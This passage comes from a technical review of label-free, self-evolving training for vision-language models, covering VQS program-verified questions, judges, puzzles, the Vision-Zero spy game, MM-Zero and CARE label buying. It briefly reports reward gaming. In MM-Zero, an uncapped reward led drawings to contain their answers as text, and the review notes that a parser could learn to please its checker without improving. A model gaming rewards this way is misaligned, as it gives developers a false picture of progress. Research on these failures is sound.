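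Freezing the judge also limits how far the solver can improve, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text-only models, using a separately trained reward model as the judge. When the judge continued to learn, the solver's scores rose through all ten rounds. Scores with a frozen judge kept pace for about three rounds, then leveled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones.

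To avoid training the judge on its own judgments, Chu and colleagues use pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. For example, an answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt. This assumption failed in the first round, when another model, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the assembled answer only 21 percent of the time. The rate was above 50 percent from the fourth round on. A VLM might count more accurately if smaller questions made it attend more closely to each object, but both responses would be wrong if it still mistook the sugar bowl for a mug.

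## Answers computed by programs or fixed by the task

A vote or a judge can only estimate whether an answer is right. If the facts in a picture are recorded in a form a program can read, the program can compute the answer. For the photograph of the table, a list of objects with one entry labeled "mug" gives a count of 1, no matter how many rollouts answer 2. The hard part is then getting a list that matches the photograph.

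*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, September 2026) takes this approach. Its method, VQS (Verifiable QA Generation for Self-Evolving Models), has the model write the list and then check it. Other methods make a known change to the image or draw the whole image with a program.

### How VQS builds a question

VQS starts with two copies of one VLM, a solver and a parser. The parser converts each image into a structured record. Given different instructions, it also checks facts and guesses answers without the image.

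The layout of the record depends on the type of picture. For a photograph, the record lists objects with their attributes, positions and relations, such as "on" or "holding". For a chart, it lists each data series with its categories and values. For an infographic, it lists labeled figures, and for a diagram, it lists parts and the arrows between them. While the parser writes, a program blocks any token that would break the layout, so every record has the right form even if its contents are wrong.

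Fixed programs called templates then read the record. Heakl and colleagues wrote 70 families of them by hand. One family generates questions about how much higher one category is than another and computes the answer by subtracting the two values. Others count objects, filter them by attribute, rank values, follow arrows or compare sums. The parser rewords each question to sound natural, but the computed answer stays the same.

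Each question must then pass a fact check. The template generates one short claim for every field it read, and the parser checks each claim against the image. If the parser rejects any claim, the question is discarded.

A blind test removes questions that don't need the image. The same model answers four times from the wording alone, and VQS drops the question if more than half of these guesses match the computed answer. A question about the color of bananas in a photograph will probably be dropped if they are yellow and kept if they are green, so the test tends to keep cases where a language prior misleads the model. However, a guess has to match exactly, and some of the published guesses are longer than one word, such as "A bird in the sky." These can't match a one-word answer even if they contain the right word, so some guessable questions may get through.

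The last step is a difficulty filter. The untrained solver answers each question eight times, and VQS keeps the question only if at least one answer, but not all eight, matches the computed one. This also removes many wrong labels, because the solver will rarely match a wrong answer caused by an unrelated parser error. The wrong labels that remain are mostly answers the solver already tends to give. If the parser records the sugar bowl as a second mug, the computed answer is 2, and a solver that often answers 2 lets the question through. The filter also limits what the solver can learn, since a solver that never counts one mug will never train on the correct answer.

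The solver trains with GRPO and earns 0.9 for matching the computed answer and 0.1 for using the right format. In the group where three rollouts answered 2 mugs and two answered 1, a correct record gives each rollout that answered 1 an advantage of +1.22 and each that answered 2 an advantage of −0.82. The majority vote gave the same numbers with the signs reversed.

### One chart question, step by step

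One published example starts with a chart of a quantity as a percentage of GDP. The parser recorded 24 yearly values, from 4.1 in 2000 to 4.8 in each of 2021, 2022 and 2023. A template summed the three highest to get 14.4 and generated the question "What is the sum of the three highest values?" The parser proposed changing "three highest" to "three largest", but a rule against new content words blocked the change.

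In the example, the model then read all 24 values back from the chart as a fact check, although the paper describes this check as a series of yes-or-no answers. It confirmed 21 of them. For the last three years it read values between 5.4 and 5.45, which agree with the chart but not with the values being checked, so VQS dropped the question.

The record also left out part of the chart, which the check could not have caught because it covers only what the record contains. The chart continues to 2030, where the value reaches 5.9, but the record stops at 2023, probably because the layout allows only 24 points per series. If the last three values in the record had matched the checker's readings, every claim would have passed and the computed answer would have been 16.3, although the three highest values in the chart add up to at least 16.8. A photograph's record holds at most ten objects, so the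 same problem could occur when a template counts things in a crowded scene.

Another example passed every filter. The parser recorded 1,334 for China and 340 for the United States from an infographic, and a template subtracted them to get 994. The checker read both numbers back correctly, and none of the four blind guesses matched the answer. The final question was "How much higher is China than the U.S.?" The label is correct, but the question leaves out what the numbers measure, so it is clear only to someone who already knows which figures to compare.

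### How often the labels are right

Human raters checked answers from three sources against the images, using 500 questions split equally among the four types of picture. Majority voting took the most frequent of five solver answers and kept it if at least two agreed. A model judge reviewed the same five answers and selected one it accepted.

| Source of the label | Questions kept | Correct among those kept |
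|---|---|---|
| VQS | 76.0% | 94.4% |
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 82.2% |

These percentages correspond to about 21 wrong labels for VQS, 109 for the majority vote and 81 for the judge. The numbers of correct labels are much closer, at about 359, 351 and 373. VQS finds about as many correct answers as the other two methods but lets far fewer wrong ones into training.

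Part of VQS's advantage comes from being stricter, since a vote that kept fewer questions would also be more accurate. But strictness can't explain the whole gap with voting. Even if the vote had dropped another 80 questions to match VQS, all with wrong labels, it would have been right on only about 92 percent of the rest. The judge could in principle have matched VQS's accuracy by dropping more questions with wrong labels.

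It isn't entirely clear whether all three sources answered the same questions. The main text describes the 500 questions as shared, but according to the appendix, the voting and judging methods start from free-form questions that the model writes itself, which may be harder to answer.

At every model size, at least 99 percent of the questions in a 437-question check still matched the program's computation after rewording. The largest model made four mistakes, each time swapping the two years in a yes-or-no comparison.

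### Benchmark results

Heakl and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL and compared VQS with five earlier methods. The table shows the average change over ten benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| EvoLMM | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| iReasoner | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Vision-Zero | +0.78 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
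| VISE | +1.01 | +1.04 | +0.66 |
| VQS | +3.18 | +2.32 | +2.43 |

VQS raised all ten benchmark scores at all three model sizes, but unevenly. MMMU rose by 7.4 to 9.6 points and ScienceQA by 3.8 to 7.4. Together they account for roughly half of the total gain in the smallest and largest models and roughly two thirds in the middle one. The other eight benchmarks rose by an average of 2.1 points in the smallest model, 1.0 in the middle one and 1.6 in the largest.

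The scores for the earlier methods call for some caution. For the smallest model, EvoLMM's changes on ScienceQA and OK-VQA are identical to those Venkatraman and colleagues reported, so at least some of the figures probably come from the same runs. The paper also reports no repeated runs. VQS improved three other models as well, by 1.8 points on Gemma3-12B, 1.5 on InternVL3-8B and 1.8 on Llama-3.2-11B, but the paper has no comparison with earlier methods on those models.

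The largest gains came from templates that combine several facts. Scores rose 7.4 points on questions about the difference between two chart values and 5.8 points on questions about following arrows in a diagram, but fell 0.2 points on questions about whether an object is present. The base model could probably answer the simple questions already.

### Which parts of VQS matter

The parser also learns without labels. For each of 12,000 images, it writes four different records, and the checker tests every claim in each. VQS keeps the record with the highest share of confirmed claims if that share is at least 0.10 above the average of the four and the record makes at least four claims. VQS then trains the parser to reproduce the 4,792 records it kept.

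A parser that trains on the checker's verdicts could learn to produce records that the checker accepts without becoming more accurate. The team tested for this by comparing the parser's records with human annotations, using F1, a score that penalizes both invented and missing items. The parser did become more accurate, with F1 rising by 5.0 points on photographs, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams.

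The next table gives the smallest model's average score in percent after removing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 59.2 |
| Full VQS | 62.4 |
| No difficulty filter | 62.1 |
| No enforced record layout | 61.9 |
| No blind test | 61.8 |
| No fact check | 60.9 |
| No parser training | 58.0 |

Differences of 0.3 to 0.6 points are too small to rank the minor parts from single runs. Training the parser clearly mattered most, but the checker's choice of records explains only a little of that effect. The solver scored 61.5 when the parser learned to imitate one of its four records at random, compared with 62.4 when the checker chose the record claim by claim. Heakl and colleagues don't explain why a parser gains so much from copying random samples of its own output.

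Without parser training, the solver ended up worse than before its own training. The paper suggests that wrong labels were responsible, since 13.2 percent of the answers from the untrained parser's records were wrong. The error rate alone can't explain the drop, though, because the majority vote was wrong more often than that in the human check, and VisPlay, which relies on such votes, still raised the smallest model's average slightly. The parser's errors may follow a pattern, such as misreading the same kind of axis every time, and such errors did more harm than random ones in Wilson and colleagues' text-only experiments.

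That result also makes it less likely that VQS helps only by teaching the solver the expected answer format, because the solver that got worse practiced the same format. The ablations don't include a solver trained on VQS questions with majority-vote answers instead of computed ones. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from better labels and how much from better questions.

### More training cycles

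Over three cycles, the smallest model's average gain grew from 3.18 to 3.41 and then 3.84 points. Each cycle used the same images but generated new questions from the templates and combined them with the old ones. Scores on nine of the ten benchmarks improved in every cycle. The exception, MMStar, peaked after the first cycle but finished 0.9 points above its starting score.

From the second cycle on, VQS favors questions that the solver gets right about half the time. It samples eight answers per question and weights the question by

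w(s) = exp(−((s − 0.5) / 0.15)²)

where s is the share of answers that match the computed one. A question with four matches in eight is about 16 times as likely to appear in training as one with two or six. Questions that the solver always or never gets right have a weight of zero.

VisPlay's questioner also aims for a split of about half, but it measures the split by agreement with the majority answer, and its label accuracy fell as training continued. Harder questions don't make VQS's labels worse in the same way, because the solver's votes don't determine those labels. VQS's steady gains are consistent with this, although no human raters checked the labels from the later cycles.

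### How independent is the checker?

Like RISE's supervisor, the checker has the same weights as the model whose work it checks. To test how much this matters, the team collected 1,170 claims from 150 records and added 247 false ones, made by changing a number or a label. The checker rejected 244 of the 247 false claims, so it doesn't just approve every claim.

Planted errors are easier to catch than the parser's own mistakes, which matter most here. If a bar stands at 45 and the team changes the claim to 80, the checker only has to read the bar roughly right. If the parser itself read the bar as 55, a checker with the same weights may well read 55 too. The paper's figures suggest that this happens often. The checker accepted 94.4 percent of the parser's claims, but in a separate hand check of 150 samples, only 87.6 percent of the trained parser's claims were correct. If the two samples are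 comparable, the checker missed more than half of the parser's mistakes, even if it never rejected a true claim.

Four other models graded the same claims. Among the claims the checker accepted, at least two of the four models rejected 26.7 percent of those about diagram arrows, 8.3 percent of those about chart values and none of those about whether an object exists. These models can be wrong too, so the figures show where to look for errors but don't measure how many there are.

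Using a checker from a different developer didn't help. SmolVLM2, which is about the same size as the original checker, accepted 5.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 1.2 percent for the original. Two eight-billion-parameter models from different families agreed with each other more than the original checker agreed with the larger version of the same model. Heakl and colleagues conclude that an independent check needs a larger model, which would count as external supervision.

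### What the templates add from outside

In VQS, people decided what kinds of facts a record can hold, what questions to ask about them and how to compute each answer, but they do not label any images. This is more outside help than a prompt provides. The help consists of arithmetic and logic, with no information about any particular image.

The templates can't produce questions about anything the record doesn't contain, such as why sales fell in a chart, what a person in a photograph is about to do, or how long the unmarked side of a triangle is. Adding families steadily raised the average gain, from 1.9 points with ten families to 3.2 with all 70, and the gain was still rising at that point.

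The team also had the model write each question together with a program to answer it. Only 85.3 percent of the programs computed what their question asked, and the solver's average was 61.4 percent, one point lower than with the human-written templates. The solver still achieved about two thirds of the full gain, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on people writing the questions.

### Puzzles made from the image

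When a program alters an image, the exact change is known, so it can serve as the answer to a puzzle in which the model must identify it. The puzzle requires no record of what the image contains. VISE also uses known changes, but to test whether the model's boxes move correctly.

*SSL-R1* (2026) shows the model a picture and a rotated copy and asks for the angle. It also cuts pictures into patches for the model to put back in order. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) sets the reward for a jigsaw to the share of tiles in the right place, so GRPO can still learn from a group of attempts when none of them solves the whole puzzle. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) mixes pieces from two pictures and asks the model to separate and order them. The labels for the two groups are arbitrary, so the program scores both labelings and keeps the higher score.

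These labels are essentially free of error and require very little outside input beyond the choice of puzzle. But they contain very little information about what a picture shows. A model can reassemble the photograph of the table by matching edges and textures, without having to distinguish the sugar bowl from a mug.

### Vision-Zero: a game with a known answer

A game can require more reasoning than a jigsaw and still have a known answer. In the spy game from *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays four civilians, who see the same picture, and a spy, who sees an altered version. Each player knows its own role. Over two rounds, each player gives a one-sentence clue about its picture, and the spy tries to blend in. The civilians then vote on who the spy is.

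A correct vote scores 1, a wrong vote −1, and "n/a" −0.5. A civilian who guesses at random among the four other players also scores −0.5 on average, so voting is better than answering "n/a" whenever the clues make a guess more accurate than chance. These rewards are reliable, and the civilians train on them with GRPO.

The reward for clues is less secure because it depends on the votes:

spy: −0.1 × (v_s − v̄)

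civilian j: 0.025 × (v_s − v̄) − 0.1 × (v_j − v̄)

Here v_s is the number of votes for the spy, v_j the number for civilian j, and v̄ the average number per civilian. If three votes go to the spy and one to a civilian, the spy gets −0.275, the civilian with one vote about −0.01, and the other three about +0.09 each. The rewards sum to zero. If the voters misjudge an honest clue, the civilian who gave it loses reward. Wang and colleagues found that training on clues alone improved slowly and leveled off early, which they attribute to poor voting. Their full method alternates between the two stages.

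The program has a record of who the spy is, but it can't check whether a clue is true. If all four civilians mistake the sugar bowl for a mug, their clues will agree, and the game gives them no reason to correct the mistake.

The altered picture is the main outside contribution. For 2,000 pairs, a rendering program drew simple scenes of four to six colored shapes, then changed the shape and color of two of them. Another 1,000 pairs came from ImgEdit, an existing collection of edited photographs. For 1,000 charts, the main text says that Gemini 2.5 Flash swapped values, but the appendix says that GPT-4o read each chart into a table, swapped two entries and passed the result to a plotting program. The prompts in the appendix also conflict with the main description, because they describe the spy's picture to the players as blank.

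Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 41.1 percent on six reasoning benchmarks before training. Its average rose to 44.3 after training on the rendered shapes, 44.5 after the photographs and 44.3 after the charts. The paper lists 43.3 for the charts, but the six scores average 44.3. Colored shapes helped with mathematics as much as real photographs did, so the model probably learned more about comparing and reasoning than about the content of the pictures. The subject of the images did matter on tasks that resembled the training data. Only the chart-trained model clearly improved at reading infographics, from 82.3 to 86.5 percent.

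Faulty pictures also had little effect on the results. In another test, the team gave the spy a blank picture in 10 percent of the pairs and an unaltered copy in another 10 percent. The average was 43.9 percent, compared with 44.1 percent without the faults. An unaltered copy leaves no visual difference to find, but the spy is still told its role and may reveal it through what it describes.

### Drawing the image as well

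VQS turns an image into a record and can get the record wrong. A program can avoid this by starting with the record and drawing the image from it. *Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does this for video. A library of programs simulates events, such as a ball hidden under one of several moving cups, and each run produces both the video and a log of what happened. The log supplies the correct answer and the time of the deciding event. In one example, most of the eight sampled answers picked the wrong option, while the log gave the right one.

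A VLM receives only some frames of a video, so it can miss an event that starts and finishes between two of them, even if the log records the event correctly. Zhu and colleagues therefore recompute every answer from the sampled frames and discard the question if the answer changes. They also recompute each answer twice more, once with the events reversed and once with them shuffled. If the answer stays the same both times, they drop the question, because a single frame may be enough to answer it.

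The model can reword questions and invent wrong options, but each question stays tied to an answer from the log. To earn full reward, the solver must also say what happened and when. Although the model trained only on these simple videos, its average score across twelve real-video benchmarks improved. The library comes from outside and determines which kinds of events can happen, so the model can choose only among rule changes that the library allows.

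*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the drawing program too, so training needs no existing images. Three copies of one VLM serve as proposer, coder and solver. The proposer describes a picture and writes an easy question with its answer, plus a hard question. The coder turns the description into SVG, a text format for drawings, and ordinary software renders it. The solver then answers both questions.

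In MM-Zero, only the easy question has an answer fixed in advance. If the description gives a bar a value of 60 and the solver reads 60 from the drawing, the coder has probably drawn that bar correctly. The solver trains only on the hard questions, whose labels come from a majority vote, so training can reward a wrong answer. If the hard question is how many bars rise above 50, a program could compute the count from the bar heights in the drawing code, but MM-Zero doesn't do this.

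The easy question also gave the model a way to cheat. The proposer's reward for each drawing is

min(e, 0.5) + min(c, 1 − c)

plus terms for variety, where e is the share of solver answers that match the easy answer and c is the majority's share on the hard question. When Li and colleagues removed the cap of 0.5 on e, the drawings increasingly had answers written in them as text, which made the easy questions trivial. Qwen3-VL-8B then gained 2.0 points over three rounds, compared with 3.4 for the full method. Their evidence for the shortcut is a reading of ten samples per round.

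Removing the penalty for repeating one type of picture was more harmful. The proposer and coder drifted toward pictures that are easy to draw, such as histograms. The solver's average fell from 51.7 percent after the first round to 49.4 percent after the third, below its starting score of 50.3 percent.

The full version of MM-Zero raised the average over ten benchmarks from 50.7 to 54.1 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 50.9 to 56.0 percent for MiMo-VL-7B. After two more rounds, the Qwen model averaged 54.5 percent according to the paper's table but 56.6 according to its text. The pictures are all simple drawings, so the model can't directly practice reading photographs. People still supplied the list of picture types, detailed instructions for making them complex, and the rendering software. The model's knowledge of what charts and maps look like came from its original training.

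Running code seems to provide better training data than the model's own judgment in at least one related case. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), a model that both reads and generates images improved more on charts when trained on examples verified by running code than when trained on the images it had rated highest. The survey found no image-generation study that compared program checks with frozen or changing model judges over the same number of training rounds.

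## How self-evolving training compares with training on real labels

The clearest way to measure how much labels help is to train one model twice on the same questions, once with the answers and once without. Wu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy across five visual mathematics and logic benchmarks, in percent. Before this training, the model averaged 34.6%.

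| Training | True answers used | Geometry3K | GeoQA | MMR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 35.9 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 37.7 | 37.5 | 37.7 |
| GRPO with majority vote | No | 35.4 | 36.0 | 36.1 |
| Answer share adjusted by the frozen judge | No | 37.9 | 37.0 | 37.0 |

Majority voting improved scores by a quarter to a half as much as GRPO with true answers. It scored lower than labeled GRPO in all 15 comparisons (five benchmarks for each of three training sets). The average gap was 1.5 to 2.3 points, which agrees well with earlier experiments by Wei and colleagues, where majority-vote runs finished up to two points behind labeled ones.

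The judge closed most of that gap. On GeoQA and MMR1, the adjusted reward produced about four fifths of the improvement that labeled GRPO did, and on Geometry3K it finished 0.2 points ahead of labeled GRPO. That lead depends on one benchmark, MathVision, where the adjusted reward scored 30.9 percent and labeled GRPO scored 29.1, a difference of five or six problems. Labeled GRPO was ahead in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

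The judge method also had two advantages unrelated to labels. It can rank rollouts that share an answer, and it normalizes rewards differently. Training on true answers could use both, but the comparison doesn't include such a run, so it may understate what labels can add.

Among label-free methods, majority voting nearly matched supervised fine-tuning and the judge method beat it, but these comparisons change both the training algorithm and the source of the answers. When both methods used true answers, GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

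### What this comparison leaves out

People wrote all the questions in these experiments, so only the answers were missing. The results therefore don't reflect the harm that vague or unanswerable questions cause in systems such as EvoLMM and VisPlay.

Training without labels didn't save computing time. Majority voting took about as long as GRPO with labels, which took about 10.5 hours on eight GPUs.

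The model's responses became less varied even when it was trained on correct labels. Averaged over MathVision and DynaMath, the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers was correct fell from 57 to 53 percent after labeled GRPO. The drop was about the same as with the judge method and less than half as large as with majority voting.

A text-only experiment suggests that labels may also help in ways that single-answer accuracy doesn't capture. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, with the same questions at every step. The only difference was the reward, which was based on votes among the model's own answers in one run and on true answers in the other. Both rewards pushed the model in the same overall direction at every checkpoint they examined, but by the end of training, the model trained on true answers gave more accurate majority answers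 on new problems. Training on votes mainly made single answers more reliable.

Their measurements also show why a wrong label may do little harm to its own question. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, less than 1 percent of the change in a question's output came from that question, and the rest came from the others. For their main model, the direction shared by correct updates began to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 questions per batch. EvoLMM's main text gives a batch size of 1, which is far below that, although errors can also average out over many small updates.

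### When the model also writes the questions

He et al. compared VisPlay, in which the model writes its own questions, with one pass of GRPO over the human-written questions and answers for the same image collection. In averages recalculated from the seven benchmark scores, VisPlay scored higher on the three-billion-parameter model (48.8 percent versus 47.1) and lower on the seven-billion-parameter model (49.9 percent versus 50.7).

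HallusionBench, the yes/no test of visual errors, has a large effect on both results. The larger VisPlay model scored 92.3 percent on it, while the larger model trained on labels scored 66.6. But VisPlay's score was 66.9 before training and then 80.3, 67.7 and 92.3 after successive rounds, so the last figure is a poor measure of lasting improvement. Without HallusionBench, training on labels leads by 1.8 points on the smaller model and 5.2 on the larger. The widest gap is on MathVerse, where the larger model scored 53.2 percent after training on labels and 39.1 after VisPlay.

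The two runs differed in their questions, labels and amount of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of missing answers. Unlike Wu and colleagues' experiment, it does compare a complete self-evolving system with training on ordinary labeled data.

### Why gains from different papers can't be ranked

The methods can't simply be ranked by their reported improvements, because papers report different starting accuracies for the same models. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, that four teams measured for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any extra training.

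| Benchmark | Thawakar and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | He and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.5 | 58.7 | – | – |
| MathVerse | 43.8 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
| MathVision | 23.9 | 23.2 | 24.1 | 25.0 |
| MMMU | 51.1 | 49.7 | 23.1 | – |
| ChartQA | 84.0 | 79.5 | – | 85.7 |

The difference of nearly ten points on MathVista is almost five times EvoLMM's gain there. Teams may use different prompts, response-length limits, benchmark subsets and grading methods. Thawakar and colleagues used a public evaluation program, while He and colleagues had a language model decide whether each answer was correct. A language model should accept more oddly formatted answers than a program that looks for an exact match, yet He and colleagues report by far the lowest starting score on MMMU. Grading alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

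Newer models have the same problem. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.0 percent on MathVision in Wu and colleagues' tests but 27.3 percent in Xu and colleagues' tests. Training with RISE raised the latter score to 36.1 percent. This was the model's largest gain on any benchmark, but the result was still about 17 points below the score Wu and colleagues measured without training. Wu and colleagues used a subset of MathVision, but it can't be much easier in general, because the two teams' scores for the older model differ by less than two points. Some of RISE's gain may come from the model adapting to the test conditions.

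Results for the same method can also differ greatly between papers. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* reports much smaller gains for EvoLMM and VisPlay on three sizes of Qwen3-VL than the original papers reported on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the changes in percentage points and includes every benchmark the original and later tests share.

| Method and benchmark | Original paper, 7B | Later test, 2B | Later test, 4B | Later test, 8B |
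|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLMM, average of all benchmarks | +1.29 | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| EvoLMM, InfographicVQA | +0.62 | +1.67 | +0.85 | +0.79 |
| EvoLMM, ScienceQA | +1.20 | +3.59 | +0.95 | +1.08 |
| EvoLMM, MMMU | +0.90 | +0.16 | +0.85 | +1.44 |
| VisPlay, average of all benchmarks | +9.51 | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| VisPlay, MMMU | +15.17 | +0.35 | +0.25 | +2.49 |

EvoLMM did about as well as before on the three benchmarks both papers used. Its average fell because the original paper included ChartQA and MathVista, where EvoLMM gained most, while the later paper included several tests on which it gained nothing or did worse. VisPlay's gain did shrink on the one benchmark available for comparison. The Qwen3-VL models started much higher on MMMU, between 38.9 and 50.1 percent, so they had less to gain from learning the expected answer format.

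The later paper's explanation is that rewards for agreement depend on how good the model already is. EvoLMM raised the smallest model's score on ScienceQA, where it started high, and lowered its score on OK-VQA, where it started low. But SEED-Bench, a broad multiple-choice test of image understanding, doesn't fit this pattern. The two larger models started at about 75 percent on it, and all five earlier self-evolving methods lowered their scores.

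The newer models also don't seem too good to improve, because RISE raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average by four points in Xu and colleagues' tests. The later paper's team had a competing method, and settings chosen for an older model may not suit a newer one. No experiment separates these possibilities.

### Random rewards and repeated runs

A model can improve during reinforcement learning for reasons largely unrelated to whether its rewards are correct. One way to check is to train it with random rewards. If the score still rises, the real reward doesn't account for all of the gain.

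Text-only models sometimes improve under random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, trained on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates each. The two checkpoints had different outcomes, so the result depended on the model and not just on which responses happened to be rewarded. A useful control therefore has to start from the same checkpoint as the method being tested. In a related experiment, prompts made of random tokens with no hint of a task led to little improvement, so practice on a recognizable task seems to matter even when the rewards carry no information.

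Venkatraman and colleagues' random-reward control for VLMs covered only captioning, so it doesn't show how random rewards would affect accuracy on mathematics or charts. Wu and colleagues' main comparison has no random-reward run, so part of the 0.8 to 1.5 point gain from majority voting could come from practice alone. This doubt applies less to the gap between training on majority votes and training on true answers, because both runs practiced on the same questions.

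A second control replaces the images. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, point out that labeled reinforcement learning can raise VLM benchmark scores even when training includes no visual information. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model, using true answers, to find a target in a crowded scene. Its accuracy rose from 42.5 to 87.5 percent on scenes denser than any in training. When they trained on blank gray pictures instead, four runs with different random seeds produced almost none of this gain. Adding a caption that gave away the answer during training cut the gain by nearly two thirds, although the images and rewards stayed the same. So even with correct labels, a model may not learn to use the images if it can earn the reward another way.

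Repeated runs would show which differences are larger than chance. In the text-only majority-vote runs with five random seeds, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points per benchmark. If VLM training varies as much, the difference between two five-benchmark averages has a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.0 points, depending on whether benchmark scores rise and fall together. By that estimate, labeled GRPO's lead over majority voting is probably real, especially because it appears in every comparison. Labeled GRPO scores between 0.2 points below and 0.7 points above the judge method, a difference too small to interpret from single runs.

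### Buying a few true labels

Developers can also label only some of the training data. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR), in which the training program requests true answers to some questions during training. They tested RLAVR on text-only models, after their masking experiment had linked collapse to wrong pseudo-labels.

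The program needs to know which labels are worth buying. For this, they compare the GRPO advantages that a group of rollouts would get from the true answer with those it would get from the vote:

s = √(Σ_i (A_i − Ã_i)²)

Here A_i is the advantage of rollout i under the true answer and Ã_i is its advantage under the vote. If the vote is right, s is 0 and a label would change nothing. For the photograph with one mug, three rollouts gave the answer 2 and two gave 1, so replacing the vote with the true answer reverses the sign of every advantage. The value of s is then about 4.47, the maximum for five rollouts.

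If the model answered 2 in all five rollouts, every advantage would be zero with either answer as the label, so s would be 0. Providing the correct answer can't help until the model gives that answer at least occasionally.

Calculating s requires the correct answer, so a method called CARE estimates it with two small classifiers. Their inputs include how the answers split, how long the responses are and the model's internal activations. The first classifier predicts whether the majority vote is right. CARE keeps the pseudo-labels with the highest predicted confidence and weights them by that confidence. For the remaining questions, the second classifier predicts how many rollouts outside the majority are correct, which determines the expected s. CARE requests real labels for the questions with the highest expected s and drops the rest. These labels are also used to train the classifiers.

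The main experiment used about 17,000 competition problems, with a budget to buy real labels for 20 percent of them. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks. In the column for random purchases, the other 80 percent of problems kept their majority-vote labels.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Random 20% of labels | CARE, 20% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
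| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

CARE closed 55 to 88 percent of the gap between training with majority voting and training on full labels. Adding labels for randomly chosen examples was no better overall than adding none. On the smallest model, CARE matched full labeling with 40 percent of the labels and beat it with 80 percent.

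Choosing which labels to buy explains only part of CARE's advantage. Wang and colleagues also tested an idealized version that was given the true value of s for every question but kept all the remaining pseudo-labels. It averaged 22.8, 35.0 and 39.5 percent on the three models, below CARE each time. The competing methods improved when trained on the purchased labels alone. Wrong pseudo-labels can apparently cancel the benefit of thousands of correct answers, so discarding doubtful questions matters as much as choosing which labels to buy.

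Nobody has shown that this works as well for a VLM. The classifiers would have to detect when a confident majority answer comes from misreading the image, and their labeled examples would come only from questions the program had already selected for labeling.

Self-evolving training can also improve a model that has already had supervised training. Wu and colleagues started from Vision-R1-7B, a VLM that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Their judge method raised its average on three benchmarks from 34.8 to 36.8 percent, but majority voting alone left it almost unchanged at 34.7 percent.

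### Rating image quality by voting on pairs

Label-free training has compared more favorably with training on human labels in image quality assessment, a task with no single correct answer. The model judges how good a picture looks, for example whether it is blurred, noisy or badly compressed. The usual labels are averages of many people's ratings, which are expensive to collect. *Self-Evolving Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment via Voting and Ranking* (Wen, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced these labels with votes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

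In their method, EvoQuality, the model compares two pictures 32 times and votes on which looks better. The program shuffles the order of the pictures so that a preference for the first one doesn't decide the vote. The model then rates each picture separately on a scale from 1 to 5, again 32 times. For each rating q of picture x, the program estimates the probability that x is better than picture y:

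p = Φ((q − m_y) / √(v_x + v_y + γ))

Here m_y is the average rating of y, v_x and v_y measure how much the ratings of each picture vary, and γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The cumulative normal function, Φ, converts the result into p, the probability that x is better. The reward is √p if x won the vote and √(1 − p) if y won. A rating that gives p = 0.81 gets a reward of 0.90 if x won and about 0.44 if y won. The program averages this reward over all pairs that include x and trains the model with GRPO.

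The next table compares EvoQuality with other VLM raters. The numbers are correlations with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match. All the trained models used photographs from the KONIQ collection, but only the last four used its human ratings. The final column is an average over seven other collections, weighted by size.

| Rater | KONIQ | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 0.76 | 0.60 |
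| EvoQuality, one round | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| EvoQuality, two rounds | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| VisualQuality-R1 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Q-Insight | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Q-Align | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeQA-Score | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Models trained on KONIQ's human ratings did better on KONIQ itself, but EvoQuality did better on average across the seven other collections and beat those models on five of them. Part of its lead comes from the second round of training, which added artificially damaged copies of the photographs. Four of the seven collections consist of artificially damaged images, so this round gave EvoQuality relevant practice that the KONIQ-trained models in the table may not have had. However, EvoQuality was already ahead after the first round, which used ordinary photographs.

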